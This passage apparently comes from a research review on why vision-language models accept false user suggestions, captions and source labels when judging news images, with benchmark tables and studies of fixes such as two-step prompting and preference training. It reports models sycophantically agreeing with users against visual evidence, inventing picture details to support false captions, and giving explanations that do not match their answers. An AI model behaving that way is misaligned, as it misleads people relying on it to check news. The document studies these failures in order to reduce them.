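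Islam and colleagues also looked for the point where the reasoning first went wrong. On the clock questions, the first error was nearly always in the description of the picture, where the models reported a different position for the hands. This comes closest to a model denying what it sees, but the evidence is only suggestive because human annotators often disagreed about where such errors began, and each model had read at most 17 clocks correctly.

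### "This is from this week, right?"

Suppose the reader of the flood post asks the model to confirm that the photograph is from this week. Unlike most of the benchmark questions above, this one can't be answered by looking at the picture, so the model can agree without contradicting anything in the picture.

The suggestion may also be an assumption built into the question. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, tested questions with false assumptions, such as why there are five ducks in a picture of six. The reader could likewise ask why the town flooded this week. If the clock results carry over, the model might agree and add visual details as support, such as mud that looks fresh. The reader can check this by asking in a separate conversation whether the photograph is several years old. If the model accepts both dates, neither answer is evidence of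 when the photograph was taken.

Agreeing with a user is sometimes reasonable, because the user may know something that a blurry picture doesn't show. *BASIL* (2025), a method for testing text models, treats a stated belief as evidence. It measures how much a model's answer shifts when an unnamed person holds the belief, and how much further it shifts when the user holds it.

How much a model should change its estimate when a user disagrees depends on how the user came to their belief. Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance that the photograph is from this week. If an eyewitness says it is, and would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, the estimate should rise to about 79%. A reader who only repeats the caption would say the same thing whether or not it were true, so the estimate should stay at 30%. Both users could send the same message, so the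 model has good reason to ask how the user knows.

Some of the evidence for sycophancy could also reflect reasonable deference to the user. The models Pi and colleagues tested changed their answers slightly more often when the images were blurrier, as a careful person might. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), a study of conflicts between images and text, also warns against always trusting the image. It suggests that if an image is ambiguous or deceptive, a model may do better to point out the conflict, ask for clarification or decline to answer.

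*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) provides the most direct support for the objection, based on text-only tests of four recent models. The models adopted false claims from other sources as well as from the user, and their answers shifted further toward a claim when its source seemed more reliable. It made little difference whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if they were seeking approval. Still, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

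The stubbornness trade-off also appeared in much stronger models in these tests. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5, which appeared to resist sycophancy, also rejected many valid corrections.

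This makes the objection persuasive for unclear pictures, but not for the worst results. Qwen-VL-Max almost always followed wrong hints about puzzles, and a stranger's unsupported claim is rarely reliable enough to justify that.

### Before and after preference training

None of the three main image studies, by Pi, Rahman and Islam and their colleagues, compares the same model before and after preference training, so they can't show whether human ratings taught the models to give in to users. Li, Ji and colleagues do make this comparison, but with synthetic pairs designed to reduce sycophancy. Their study shows that preference training can make a model much less agreeable, but it doesn't test the effect of ordinary ratings.

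In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three sycophancy benchmarks to test three open text models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished versions. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after fine-tuning came from later reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which raised one model's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

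This weakens the case that ratings are the main cause, although Shapira and colleagues have shown how ratings can favour agreement. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three models' preference data, the chosen answers were on average slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by the models' internal activity.

Yang and colleagues' results conflict in one respect with those of Yao and colleagues. Yao's team found that base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but in Yang's test, base models gave up right answers more often than the fine-tuned versions did. Base models are not trained to hold a conversation and often produce malformed replies, so these rates may depend on how researchers filter the output.

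The three models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters each, and none of the tests used images. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human ratings may have influenced the three models before their own preference stage began.

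## What does a model do when a caption contradicts the picture?

A reader who asks about a news photograph may have no opinion on it, but the photograph nearly always comes with a caption, headline or post describing it. That text is often the best evidence of where and when the picture was taken, so a model that ignored it would be of little use. But models also repeat false captions, even about things visible in the picture.

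Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, paired everyday photographs with sentences presented as retrieved documents and asked models simple questions, such as what colour a bus is. Each sentence had a true and a false version, which differed only in the words that gave the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.8% of 500 questions correctly when given the true sentence. When given the false one, it answered 60.2% correctly and repeated the false claim in 33.8% of its answers. Four smaller open models replaced between 34.8% and 71.4% of their correct answers with the false claim.

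A model that calls a blue bus red when the text does may just tend to say "red", whatever the text says. To check for this, Basavaraj and Chandel paired each blue bus that the text calls red with a red bus that the text calls blue. In 28% to 41% of these pairs, the open models gave the same answer both times, so they were not consistently following either the picture or the text. A test that used only one bus from each pair would therefore overstate how often models follow the text.

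### Unusual pictures with false descriptions

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested this failure, which they call contextual sycophancy, on 998 cases. Half use AI-generated pictures of odd scenes, such as salt going into coffee, and half use ordinary photographs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question for each picture, along with a true, a false and an irrelevant sentence. For the odd pictures, the false sentence agrees with common sense. In the coffee example, the correct answer is salt and the false sentence mentions sugar.

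Lai and Huang compared seven procedures:

- Image only: the model receives the picture and the question.
- Image and text: it also receives the sentence, and an instruction to prioritise the picture if the two conflict.
- Step by step: the prompt warns that the text may be misleading and asks the model to compare it with the picture before answering.
- Firmer instruction: the prompt warns about the text and asks for an answer about this specific image.
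- Description only: the model describes the picture without seeing the text, and its description counts as the answer.
- Two steps, text in both: the model describes the picture with the text in view. A second call then answers from the description and the text, without the picture.
- Two steps, text held back: the same, except that the describing step does not see the text.

The table shows the scores on unusual pictures with false text, in percent. The image-only row has no text.

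| Procedure | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3-VL Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 26.3 | 56.3 | 35.7 | 8.6 | 36.1 | 56.2 |
| Image and text | 7.9 | 66.7 | 41.7 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 77.8 |
| Step by step | 48.1 | 46.2 | 55.1 | 65.1 | 39.5 | 55.5 |
| Firmer instruction | 50.5 | 80.8 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 76.0 |
| Description only | 49.7 | 54.9 | 35.9 | 39.7 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
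| Two steps, text in both | 63.7 | 81.8 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 64.0 | 64.5 |
| Two steps, text held back | 84.2 | 86.4 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 58.8 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.1 had the most extreme result. The false text lowered its score from 26.3% to 7.9%, and 92.0% of its answers agreed with the false sentence. Holding the text back until the answering step raised the score to 84.2%.

A second call alone does not explain this improvement. GPT-5.1 scored 11.8% in another two-call version, which used an answering prompt only to use its best judgement about conflicts. It scored 73.5% in a single call with a prompt to list what the picture showed, list the claims in the text and state whether they conflicted.

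### What do these scores measure?

Many of the questions are about what is typical. For example, the marked answer to a question about which utensil people typically use to eat soup is "fork", because the picture shows a fork. "Spoon" is a good answer to that question, with or without a misleading caption. The answering step includes an instruction to answer for this image rather than the typical case, which the basic prompts lack. Part of the rise to 84.2% therefore probably comes from clearer instructions.

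The results with true text support this reading. GPT-5.1 scored 17.8% when the sentence correctly described the unusual picture, and the two-step procedure raised that to 79.4%, even though there was no false claim to hold back. The other five models scored higher with false text than with true text when they received everything in one call. This makes more sense if the models were often answering the question about what is typical than if false text were the main problem. A false sentence conflicts with the picture and so triggers the instruction to prioritise the picture, while a true sentence does not.

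The same instruction may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.6% with no text and 52.3% with false text, since the image-only prompt did not include that instruction. Lai and Huang suggest instead that text can help some models work out what an unusual picture shows. Their comparison can't separate these explanations, because it added the text and the instruction together.

Ordinary photographs give a cleaner test, because they show what one would expect to see. On these, false text lowered GPT-5.1's score from 64.0% to 39.1%. This result is less extreme than 7.9%, but it is better evidence that the text overrode the picture. When the false claim was hedged, for example by saying that the scene "resembles" something, the score was 64.1%. News captions rarely hedge, so they are closer to the wording that lowered the score.

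Scores also depended heavily on which model wrote the false text. When GPT-4o wrote it for 100 of the unusual pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% in one call, compared with 7.9% on the full set with Gemini's text. Using two steps with the text held back still raised GPT-5.1's score to 85.0%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL Instruct and Kimi-K2.5 scored higher with one call than with two steps, by 4, 16 and 16 points respectively.

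The closest test of withholding the text compares two versions of the two-step procedure, one that shows the text to the model during the describing step and one that doesn't. On the main set, withholding the text improved GPT-5.1's result by 20.5 points and those of four other models by between 3.5 and 8.2 points. Kimi-K2.5 did 5.2 points worse without the text, and its best result came from a single call with the firmer instruction. Even this comparison is not exact, because the prompt that included the text also invited the model to use it to identify objects.

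Lai and Huang built the cases to create conflict, so none of these scores estimates how often captions mislead models in ordinary use. Scoring errors are a smaller concern, because GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers, agreed with human labels on 99.5% of 200 answers that GPT-5.1 gave to unusual pictures with false text.

### The flood photograph in one step and in two

Suppose the caption on the flood post describes the submerged car as blue, but the photograph shows a red car. A reader asks what colour the car is. If the model answers in one step, it receives the photograph, the caption and the question together, and may answer "blue". If it answers in two steps, the first step uses only the photograph and the question, and produces a report that the car is red with a confidence score of, say, 0.95. Lai and Huang's instructions for the second step are to trust a report that contradicts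 the text if its confidence is above 0.7, so the answer should be "red".

Now the reader asks where and when the flood happened. If the model answers in one step, it will probably repeat the caption, since nothing in the photograph contradicts it. If it works in two steps, it first describes brown water and two people wading past a bakery, and notes that there is no legible sign or date. Its confidence is low because the picture doesn't contain the answer. But the instructions allow it to rely on the text in the second step when confidence is below 0.4, or when the description states that the relevant evidence isn't visible. The model can therefore follow the procedure and still give the wrong town and date. For an out-of-context image, it would be safer to answer that the photograph doesn't establish the place or date.

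Ignoring the caption altogether can also lower accuracy. Basavaraj and Chandel asked the open models each question with and without the text, and used the image-only answer whenever the two differed. With false text, this raised accuracy by 19 to 44 percentage points. With true text and heavily blurred images, it lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 points, because it replaced mostly correct answers with guesses about pictures the models could not make out. A model that can use a sharp photograph to correct a false caption may therefore need the caption to understand a grainy video frame.

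### When the question contains the false claim

The describing step still receives the reader's question, so withholding the caption doesn't help if the question repeats the caption's claims. For example, a reader who has seen the caption might ask what is written on the side of the rescue boat, which assumes the picture shows a rescue boat.

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) compared direct questions about objects with questions that assume an object is there. For each image, they chose an object that was present, an unrelated object that was absent, and an absent object that would fit the scene, such as a baseball cap for a batter at a baseball game. They asked whether each object was in the picture, and then asked a question that assumed the plausible absent object was there, such as which logo was on the cap. On one set of 3,000 images, InternVL3.5-8B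 recognised 98.6% of the present objects and correctly denied 64.9% of the plausible absent ones, but it rejected the false assumption in only 41.6% of cases. Some of the drop from 64.9% to 41.6% may come from the format, because the direct questions asked for a yes or no, which made it easy to deny that the object was there.

Their remedy, HalluVL-DPO, trains a model on about 20,000 pairs of answers. They made many of the pairs by giving the model a correct hint about which objects were in a picture, to get a grounded answer, and an incorrect hint, to get a hallucinated one. HalluVL-DPO uses the usual DPO loss but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight, so that training concentrates on clear disagreements about what is in the picture. Before rescaling, the weight is 1 for near-paraphrases, 2 for answers that differ in detail and 3 when one answer mentions an object that the other does not.

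The table gives the percentage of correct responses before and after training. The last two columns come from a separate benchmark, CP-Bench, which has 750 questions with true assumptions and 750 with false ones.

| Model | Present objects recognised | Plausible absent objects denied | False assumptions rejected (CP-Bench) | True assumptions accepted (CP-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 94.9 | 58.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
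| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | 84.3 | 81.3 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 93.3 | 85.3 | 19.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 92.0 | 84.8 | 75.0 | 69.6 |

Both models became much better at rejecting false assumptions, but they also rejected many true ones. A reader who asks about a street sign that is in the photograph could be told there isn't one. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common false assumptions are. If half the questions contain one, LLaVA's overall accuracy rises from about 50% to 73%. If only one in ten does, accuracy falls from about 90% to 73%.

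*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares training with a simple change to the prompt. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini alter questions about real images so that each mentioned an object, attribute or relationship that the image contradicts, and people checked the results. The dataset has 20,000 questions, including 2,000 for testing. Llama-3.3-70B judged the answers, and the table shows the percentage that accepted the false detail.

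| Model | Original | Prompt to check the image | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 60.1 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.3 | 87.0 | 59.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 46.6 | 62.1 | 26.9 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.4 | 40.1 | 28.6 | 23.5 |

Asking the model to check the image first helped the larger Qwen model, made the smaller one worse and had no effect on GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning worked best. The reward was 1 for an answer that agreed with the reference and −1 otherwise. Llama also assigned these rewards, which could make the results look better than they are, but with GPT-4o as the judge, Qwen2-VL-7B showed a similar drop, from 48.0% to 20.5%.

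Reinforcement learning was also less stable than fine-tuning. A fifth model, InstructBLIP, began producing long, repetitive answers during training and lost about three quarters of its score on two general benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores barely changed on most general benchmarks. Every test question in the dataset contains a conflict, so the low rates in the table can't show whether the models also learned to reject true details, as they did after HalluVL-DPO.

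### Why do models follow the text?

A model may follow a false caption even if it gives text no special trust, because a caption states its answer outright while a picture needs interpretation. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of each source from the weight a model gives it:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{text's answer})}{P(\text{picture's answer})} = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

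The evidence terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far the text and the picture, each on its own, shift the model towards the text's answer. The picture's term is normally negative. The weights on these terms are $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference before it sees either source.

Some invented numbers illustrate this for the flooded car. Suppose the caption's word "blue" supplies evidence of 4, the red car in the photograph supplies −2, and the model has no prior preference. If the model weights the text at only 0.6 and the picture at 1, the weighted sum is 0.4, and the model still answers "blue" about 60% of the time.

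Barua and colleagues tested four open models on 2,765 conflicts. With clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the picture. Two of the models gave more weight to pictures, but one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, still leaned towards the text on questions about real-world scenes. The formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences when both the text and the picture were degraded, a combination the researchers had not used to set the weights. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) called the tendency to lean towards text "blind faith in text", which may therefore exaggerate how much the models favour text as such.

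The order of the inputs also matters, which is harder to justify as a sensible use of evidence. *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the instructions fixed and swapped only the order of the image and a conflicting description. Three open models answered 90% to 99% of the questions correctly from the image alone. Accuracy fell to between 24% and 70% when the false description followed the image. Putting the image last raised accuracy by 12 to 28 percentage points, and a similar effect remained when the prompt told the models to prioritise the image. Deng and colleagues found the opposite effect, but in their test the task instructions moved together with the text. For the flood post, putting the caption before the photograph is an easy precaution, but in Li and Wang's test two of the three models still scored below 50% on one of the two datasets with that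 order.

Studies of what happens inside models also suggest that poor vision is often not the cause. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models objects in unexpected colours, such as a blue banana, so the pictures conflicted with common knowledge rather than with a caption. The models' internal signals distinguished the altered picture from a normal one about equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong.

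In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) took pictures whose objects a model could count correctly, then prompted it to describe a larger number, such as four waterlilies when there were three. Three models described the false number of objects in 43% to 64% of cases. When the researchers switched off between three and ten attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of the input, the rates fell to between 1% and 10%. Two of the models share a language model but process images differently, and half of their ten most influential heads were the same. This suggests that copying the false number comes mainly from the language model.

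None of this shows that models learned to follow captions from human ratings. Lai and Huang suggest that instruction and preference training may lead some models to treat an accompanying sentence as an instruction or an authority, but they call this a hypothesis and did not test it. Their closest evidence comes from the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL, which belong to the same base family. True descriptions of unusual pictures lowered the Thinking version's score by 13.6 points and raised the Instruct version's by 3.9. The two versions differ in more than preference training, so "sycophancy" is only an analogy here. HalluVL-DPO does not test the link either, because its preference pairs did not come from people's ratings.

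## Do authority, popularity and pictures sway a model's view of news?

Besides its caption, a post has other cues that might influence a model, such as who posted it, how popular it is and whether it has a picture. The flood post, for example, might come from an account named after the town council and have half a million likes. In experiments, source names often changed models' answers. Large engagement figures did not make models trust false videos more. Adding a picture made models more willing to share news, which is not the same as believing it.

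### How the short-video study scored trust

Much of the evidence on authority and popularity comes from the short-video study by Huang and colleagues. They collected 200 videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kuaishou on health and consumer topics, such as food additives, cookware and disease prevention. Half make false claims that professional fact-checkers had debunked, and the other half match claims that a Chinese rumour-refuting platform had verified.

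Eight models rated each video from 1 (very confident that it contains no misinformation) to 7 (very confident that it does). The researchers converted each rating $r$ into a belief score:

$$\text{False video: } \max\left(\frac{r-4}{3},\,0\right) \qquad\quad \text{True video: } \max\left(\frac{4-r}{3},\,0\right)$$

They report the average on a scale from 0 to 100. A rating of 6 earns 66.7 for a false video and 0 for a true one. A neutral rating of 4 always earns 0, the same as a confidently wrong rating.

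When the models received frames and a transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 71.5, and o3 the lowest, 35.2. A model that doubted everything and rated every video 7 would beat o3, with 100 on the false half and 0 on the true half, or 50 overall. The o3 model scored 54.0 on false videos and only 16.3 on true ones, mainly because it avoided confirming that a video was right. Qwen2.5-VL did better on true videos (79.7) than on false ones (24.7). The newest of the eight models dates from July 2025.

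### Do official channels get too much trust?

To test for authority bias, Huang and colleagues gave the models a written version of each video's claim, with or without a sentence naming the channel that posted the video. The models did not see the videos in this test. The table shows average belief scores by the channel's verification status on the platform.

| Channel | False videos, name hidden | False videos, name shown | True videos, name hidden | True videos, name shown |
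|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 72.0 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Verified individual | 53.0 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 57.2 |
| Verified company | 61.5 | 61.8 | 76.3 | 81.7 |
| Verified organisation | 47.1 | 36.8 | 61.4 | 71.5 |

When channel names were shown, models scored 36.8 on false videos from verified organisations, such as government agencies and state media, and 73.0 on those from unverified accounts. Most of this gap can't be due to authority bias, because it was also there when the names were hidden. The organisations' false claims were probably harder to recognise.

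Showing the names widened the gap from 24.9 points to 36.2, so the names account for about 11 points of the gap. That estimate is shaky because, judging by the published scores, only six of the 24 videos from organisations were false. On those six, naming the channel lowered Seed-1.6-Thinking's score from 61.0 to 33.3 but didn't change either Qwen model's score.

Shuffling the names is a better test because the same claim appears under different names, so its difficulty stays the same. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, pairing each claim with names drawn at random from channels in the false and true sets. Both models were more likely to accept a claim when the name came from the true set, whether or not the claim was true.

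The names clearly influenced the verdicts, at least in these two models. It is less clear that official status was the reason, since the true set also includes names of individuals, companies and unverified accounts. When the researchers asked about the names alone, GPT-4o called 28.8% of those from the true set reliable, compared with 2.25% of those from the false set. The effect may therefore come from reputation or how trustworthy a name sounds, as well as from authority.

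### Tests that change only the label

Two experiments outside news isolate the effect of authority more cleanly. In *GradeTrap*, Dessai (2026) showed three recent models pictures of worksheets with 60 invented dilemmas, each with two defensible answers. Dessai first found which answer each model normally chose. The worksheet then showed that answer in the space for the student's handwriting and the opposite answer on a card beside it, and only the card's heading varied.

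On the 45 questions where all three models had a stable preference, they switched to the card's answer 5.4% of the time when the heading was "Alternative answer". The rate was 7.2% for a peer review, 12.3% for a teacher review and 24.9% for an official answer key. The small increase for peer review could be due to chance. The prompt had told the models to ignore the answer key, so switching to its answer was a failure to follow instructions, even though trusting an answer key is normally sensible. It was not a factual error, since both answers were defensible.

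Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models on text-only questions with a right answer. They added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct. In the five open models, the note was least effective when its wording was hedged and most effective when it called the source verified.

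Kumar and Chopra also compared this note with a user who claimed to be an expert and suggested the same wrong answer. In most models, the source had the larger effect. The two effects seem partly separate inside the models. Removing an internal signal associated with sources made Qwen3.5 accept a source's wrong answer 69.6 percentage points less often, but a user's only 16.8 points less often. Removing a signal associated with users reduced acceptance of a source's wrong answer by 10.8 points and of a user's by 41.6 points. A developer could therefore make a model less sycophantic towards users while leaving most of its deference to sources in place.

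These flip rates measure how much damage a false label can do, because the source was wrong in every case that counted as a flip. They don't show whether models trust sources more than they should, since a person might well change their answer to a trivia question after learning that a verified source contradicts it.

### When is trust in a source sound?

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for features of news that trigger readers' biases, defines authority bias as letting a credential substitute for evidence. An example is quoting "a leading nutrition expert" who calls a product devastating for children. Quoting the same expert on the results of a named study, with its sample size, would not count, because a reader can then check the basis for the claim.

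Much news is hard to check this way, so a source's record is useful evidence. From the scores in the short-video study, we can infer that 18 of the 24 videos from organisations were true, compared with 27 of the 91 from unverified accounts. With equal numbers of true and false videos overall, knowing that an organisation posted a claim should triple the odds that it is true. If a model would otherwise put the chance at 50%, it should move to 75%. If the claim contradicts its other information and it starts at 10%, it should move only to 25%. A model that went from 10% to 75% because of the name would be biased. These figures depend on how the researchers chose the videos, so they don't measure how reliable organisations are on these platforms.

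By this standard, some of what Huang and colleagues call authority bias was useful. Showing the channel names raised the average score across all videos from 65.3 to 68.1. The gain came from true videos, and the score on false ones barely changed. Even for organisations, the names probably helped on balance, because they lowered the score on six false videos by about 10 points but raised it on 18 true ones by about the same amount.

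Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found a similar mix of sense and bias in judgements of news screenshots. They changed only the newspaper's name at the top of the article. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's trust scores for eight outlets closely followed the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Among the exceptions, the model scored the *Daily Mail* as more trustworthy than the *Daily Mirror*, while the website ranks them the other way round.

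Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one well sourced and the other poorly sourced, with anonymous sources and sensational wording. They measured trust as the model's internal score for "yes" minus its score for "no", so a positive number means the model leaned towards trust. Poorly sourced articles under trusted outlets' names scored +1.58, while well-sourced articles under distrusted names scored −1.00. If the model has to choose between the two words, these scores correspond to about an 83% and a 27% chance of "yes". Overall, the outlet mattered about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing.

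That ratio probably overstates the bias, because the question was whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The outlet's reputation is a large part of the right answer to that, though not to whether an article is true. The model could also tell the two versions apart. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources, the answer depended on the article and hardly on the outlet. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's influence on trust by 89%.

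Such instructions do not always work. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) ran text-only tests in which twelve models chose between items, such as news stories, that had the same content but different sources. Several models strongly preferred particular sources, and prompts to disregard the source had little effect. The models also treated similar-looking names and web addresses alike, which an impostor could exploit. They sometimes failed to recognise a real account. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name but in only 53% under its handle on X.

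Suppose the flood post comes from an account with the town council's name. The council would know whether its streets flooded this week, so a genuine statement from it is good evidence, much better than one from an equally official body with no local knowledge. But the name does not prove that the council runs the account. Even if the council confirms this week's flood, the photograph could be from another flood, and a model checking for out-of-context images needs to catch that mistake.

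### Do likes and views make false videos more believable?

Huang and colleagues expected models to show a herd effect, meaning that they would trust a false video more if it seemed popular. The researchers gave four models invented counts of views, likes, shares and comments for each false video. The counts had nine levels, ranging from 100 views and 5 likes to 10 billion views and 550 million likes.

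The scores rose as the figures increased. A high score on a false video means that the model doubts it, so this is the opposite of a herd effect. The researchers acknowledge this in their results, suggesting that popularity makes models more confident in their initial judgements. But in their conclusion they write that models exhibit "significant Herd Effects" driven by popularity, a claim their scores do not support.

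Greater confidence could still be harmful even if the belief score improves. Suppose a model rates one false video 5 and another 3. Its average score is 16.7, since the second rating counts as zero. If large view counts make the model more confident about both, the ratings become 7 and 1 and the average rises to 50. The model now trusts the second video completely, but the score reflects only the improvement on the first.

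Huge numbers might instead make a model suspicious of sensational content. Huang and colleagues tested popularity only on false videos. Testing true ones could help separate these explanations, because their scores should also rise if popularity increases confidence, but fall if it increases suspicion.

Other evidence also doesn't suggest a simple preference for popular sources. Some models tested by Khan and colleagues preferred sources with more followers, while others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when choosing between equivalent stories. These numbers may not easily sway people in experiments either. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), engagement figures had no significant effect on how credible people found news or how willing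 they were to share it. One suggested reason is that the figures look arbitrary outside a familiar social media feed, which could also be true of numbers in a model's prompt.

### What does adding a picture change?

Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models consider news more likely to be shared when it comes with a picture. They took 500 political news items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true and half false, and showed each to four models with and without its image. The models rated how likely a social media user would be to repost the item on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to yes or no. In most runs, the prompt also described the user's personality or background.

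Adding the image increased resharing by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news. These increases are relative, so a 14.5% increase would take a sharing rate of 40% to 45.8%. Across all the news, images raised the probability of sharing by about 7 percentage points. The researchers also found a larger effect for false news when they tested the sharing rates themselves, in every model except Claude 3 Haiku. Models shared false items less often to begin with, which can make the effect on false news look larger when it is measured only as a relative increase.

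A blank image made no significant difference, so the effect came from what the pictures showed and not from the presence of an image file. The effect could be rational if some pictures provided real support for the story, but Plebe and colleagues did not pair the same text with different pictures to find out. The flood photograph would be an interesting case because it fits the story well but is not evidence of when or where the flood happened.

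The models were predicting whether somebody else would share a story, which is different from judging whether it is true. A person may share a story because it is funny or makes them angry. When the prompt described a narcissistic or psychopathic user, most models predicted more sharing of both true and false news. This is a sensible prediction about such a person, and it need not mean that the models found the news more believable. The four models, which include GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL-7B, are also fairly old.

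The verdicts in the short-video study don't show that pictures generally make models more trusting. On false videos, models scored an average of 45.5 when they saw only the frames and 47.8 when they read only the on-screen text. Qwen2.5-VL was an exception. It scored 33.0 on false videos with the text and 0.0 with the frames, which means that it did not express doubt about a single false video when it saw only the frames. It also scored 89.0 on true videos with the frames, so it seems to have trusted nearly everything it saw.

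### Did human ratings teach models these habits?

Neither main study identifies preference training as the cause. Huang's and Plebe's teams both compared finished models from different developers. Plebe's team leaves open whether the effect of images comes from training data, alignment or something else, but suggests that cautious safety training may have made Claude 3 Haiku more resistant to images. However, the overall effect of images was slightly smaller in LLaVA-1.6, a small open model, than in Claude 3 Haiku, and the models differ in many other ways.

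Khan and colleagues offer a somewhat better comparison, between two models built on the same pretrained version of Llama 3.1. One was Meta's instruction-tuned model, and the other was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The two models' source preferences differed markedly, so training after pretraining can change which sources a model favours. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings, because the models were trained in different ways on different data.

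In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that three other cognitive biases, which affect decision-making and reasoning, were stronger in models that had gone through instruction tuning. But the later experiment that swapped instruction data between models traced bias patterns mainly to pretraining, and Itzhak and colleagues found the same result in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. Both findings can be right if pretraining creates a tendency and later training makes it more visible.

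Researchers could test whether ratings make models defer to official sources by training two copies of one model, one on ratings from people who saw the source names and the other on ratings from people who did not. They could then give both copies the same claims with the source names shuffled. If ratings cause the deference, the names should affect the first copy's judgments more.

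## How does hallucination lead to wrong judgements about news?

A hallucination changes a news verdict only if the verdict depends on it. A model that calls the red car in the flood photograph blue will probably still reach the same verdict on the post. But if it invents a street sign with the name of the town in the caption, the verdict could change, because such a sign is the one detail that could show where the photograph was taken.

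### From an invented detail to a verdict

A model judges a post in roughly three steps. It describes what the picture shows, works out what that implies about the caption, and gives a verdict. An error in the first step can carry through to the verdict even if the reasoning is sound. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the caption names the right town, then hallucinates a sign with the town's name in the photograph. If such a sign is 19 times as likely to appear in a photograph from that town as in one from elsewhere, the model would be reasoning correctly when it raises its estimate to 95%. But because the sign isn't there, the estimate should have stayed at 50%.

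Invented details can also count against a true caption. Suppose somebody posts the same photograph with its real town and year, and the model reports that the red car has a foreign number plate. The plate is under water, so the model can't have read it. But a foreign plate would be some evidence against the caption, so the model may wrongly reject it.

Models seldom go back to check a false observation once it is part of their reasoning. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested this by inserting a false statement into the reasoning of multimodal models. In a sample of 3,000 reasoning traces, the models rarely flagged the false claim, although they did attend to the object it concerned. However, in 12.0% of MiMo-VL-7B's traces and 8.1% of InternVL3.5-8B's, the reasoning settled on the false answer but the model then gave the right one. The opposite happened in only 22 of the 24,451 traces compared.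 A false reason in a model's explanation therefore does not prove that the model relied on it.

A model might also settle on the verdict first. It could accept the flood post because the caption sounds plausible, and only then invent a street sign in its explanation. If so, removing the sign from the explanation wouldn't change the verdict. Researchers can check this by correcting the description and asking for the verdict again. In sycophancy tests by Islam and colleagues, restoring correct reasoning usually corrected the answer on mathematics problems but not on pathology images, so the verdict probably comes first in some cases and the description in others.

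### How many false captions could slip through?

Some invented numbers show how much damage this could do. Suppose a model catches 90% of false captions when it reads the picture correctly, but only 30% when it invents support for the caption. If it invents support for a share $h$ of false captions, the share it catches is:

$$0.9(1-h) + 0.3h = 0.9 - 0.6h$$

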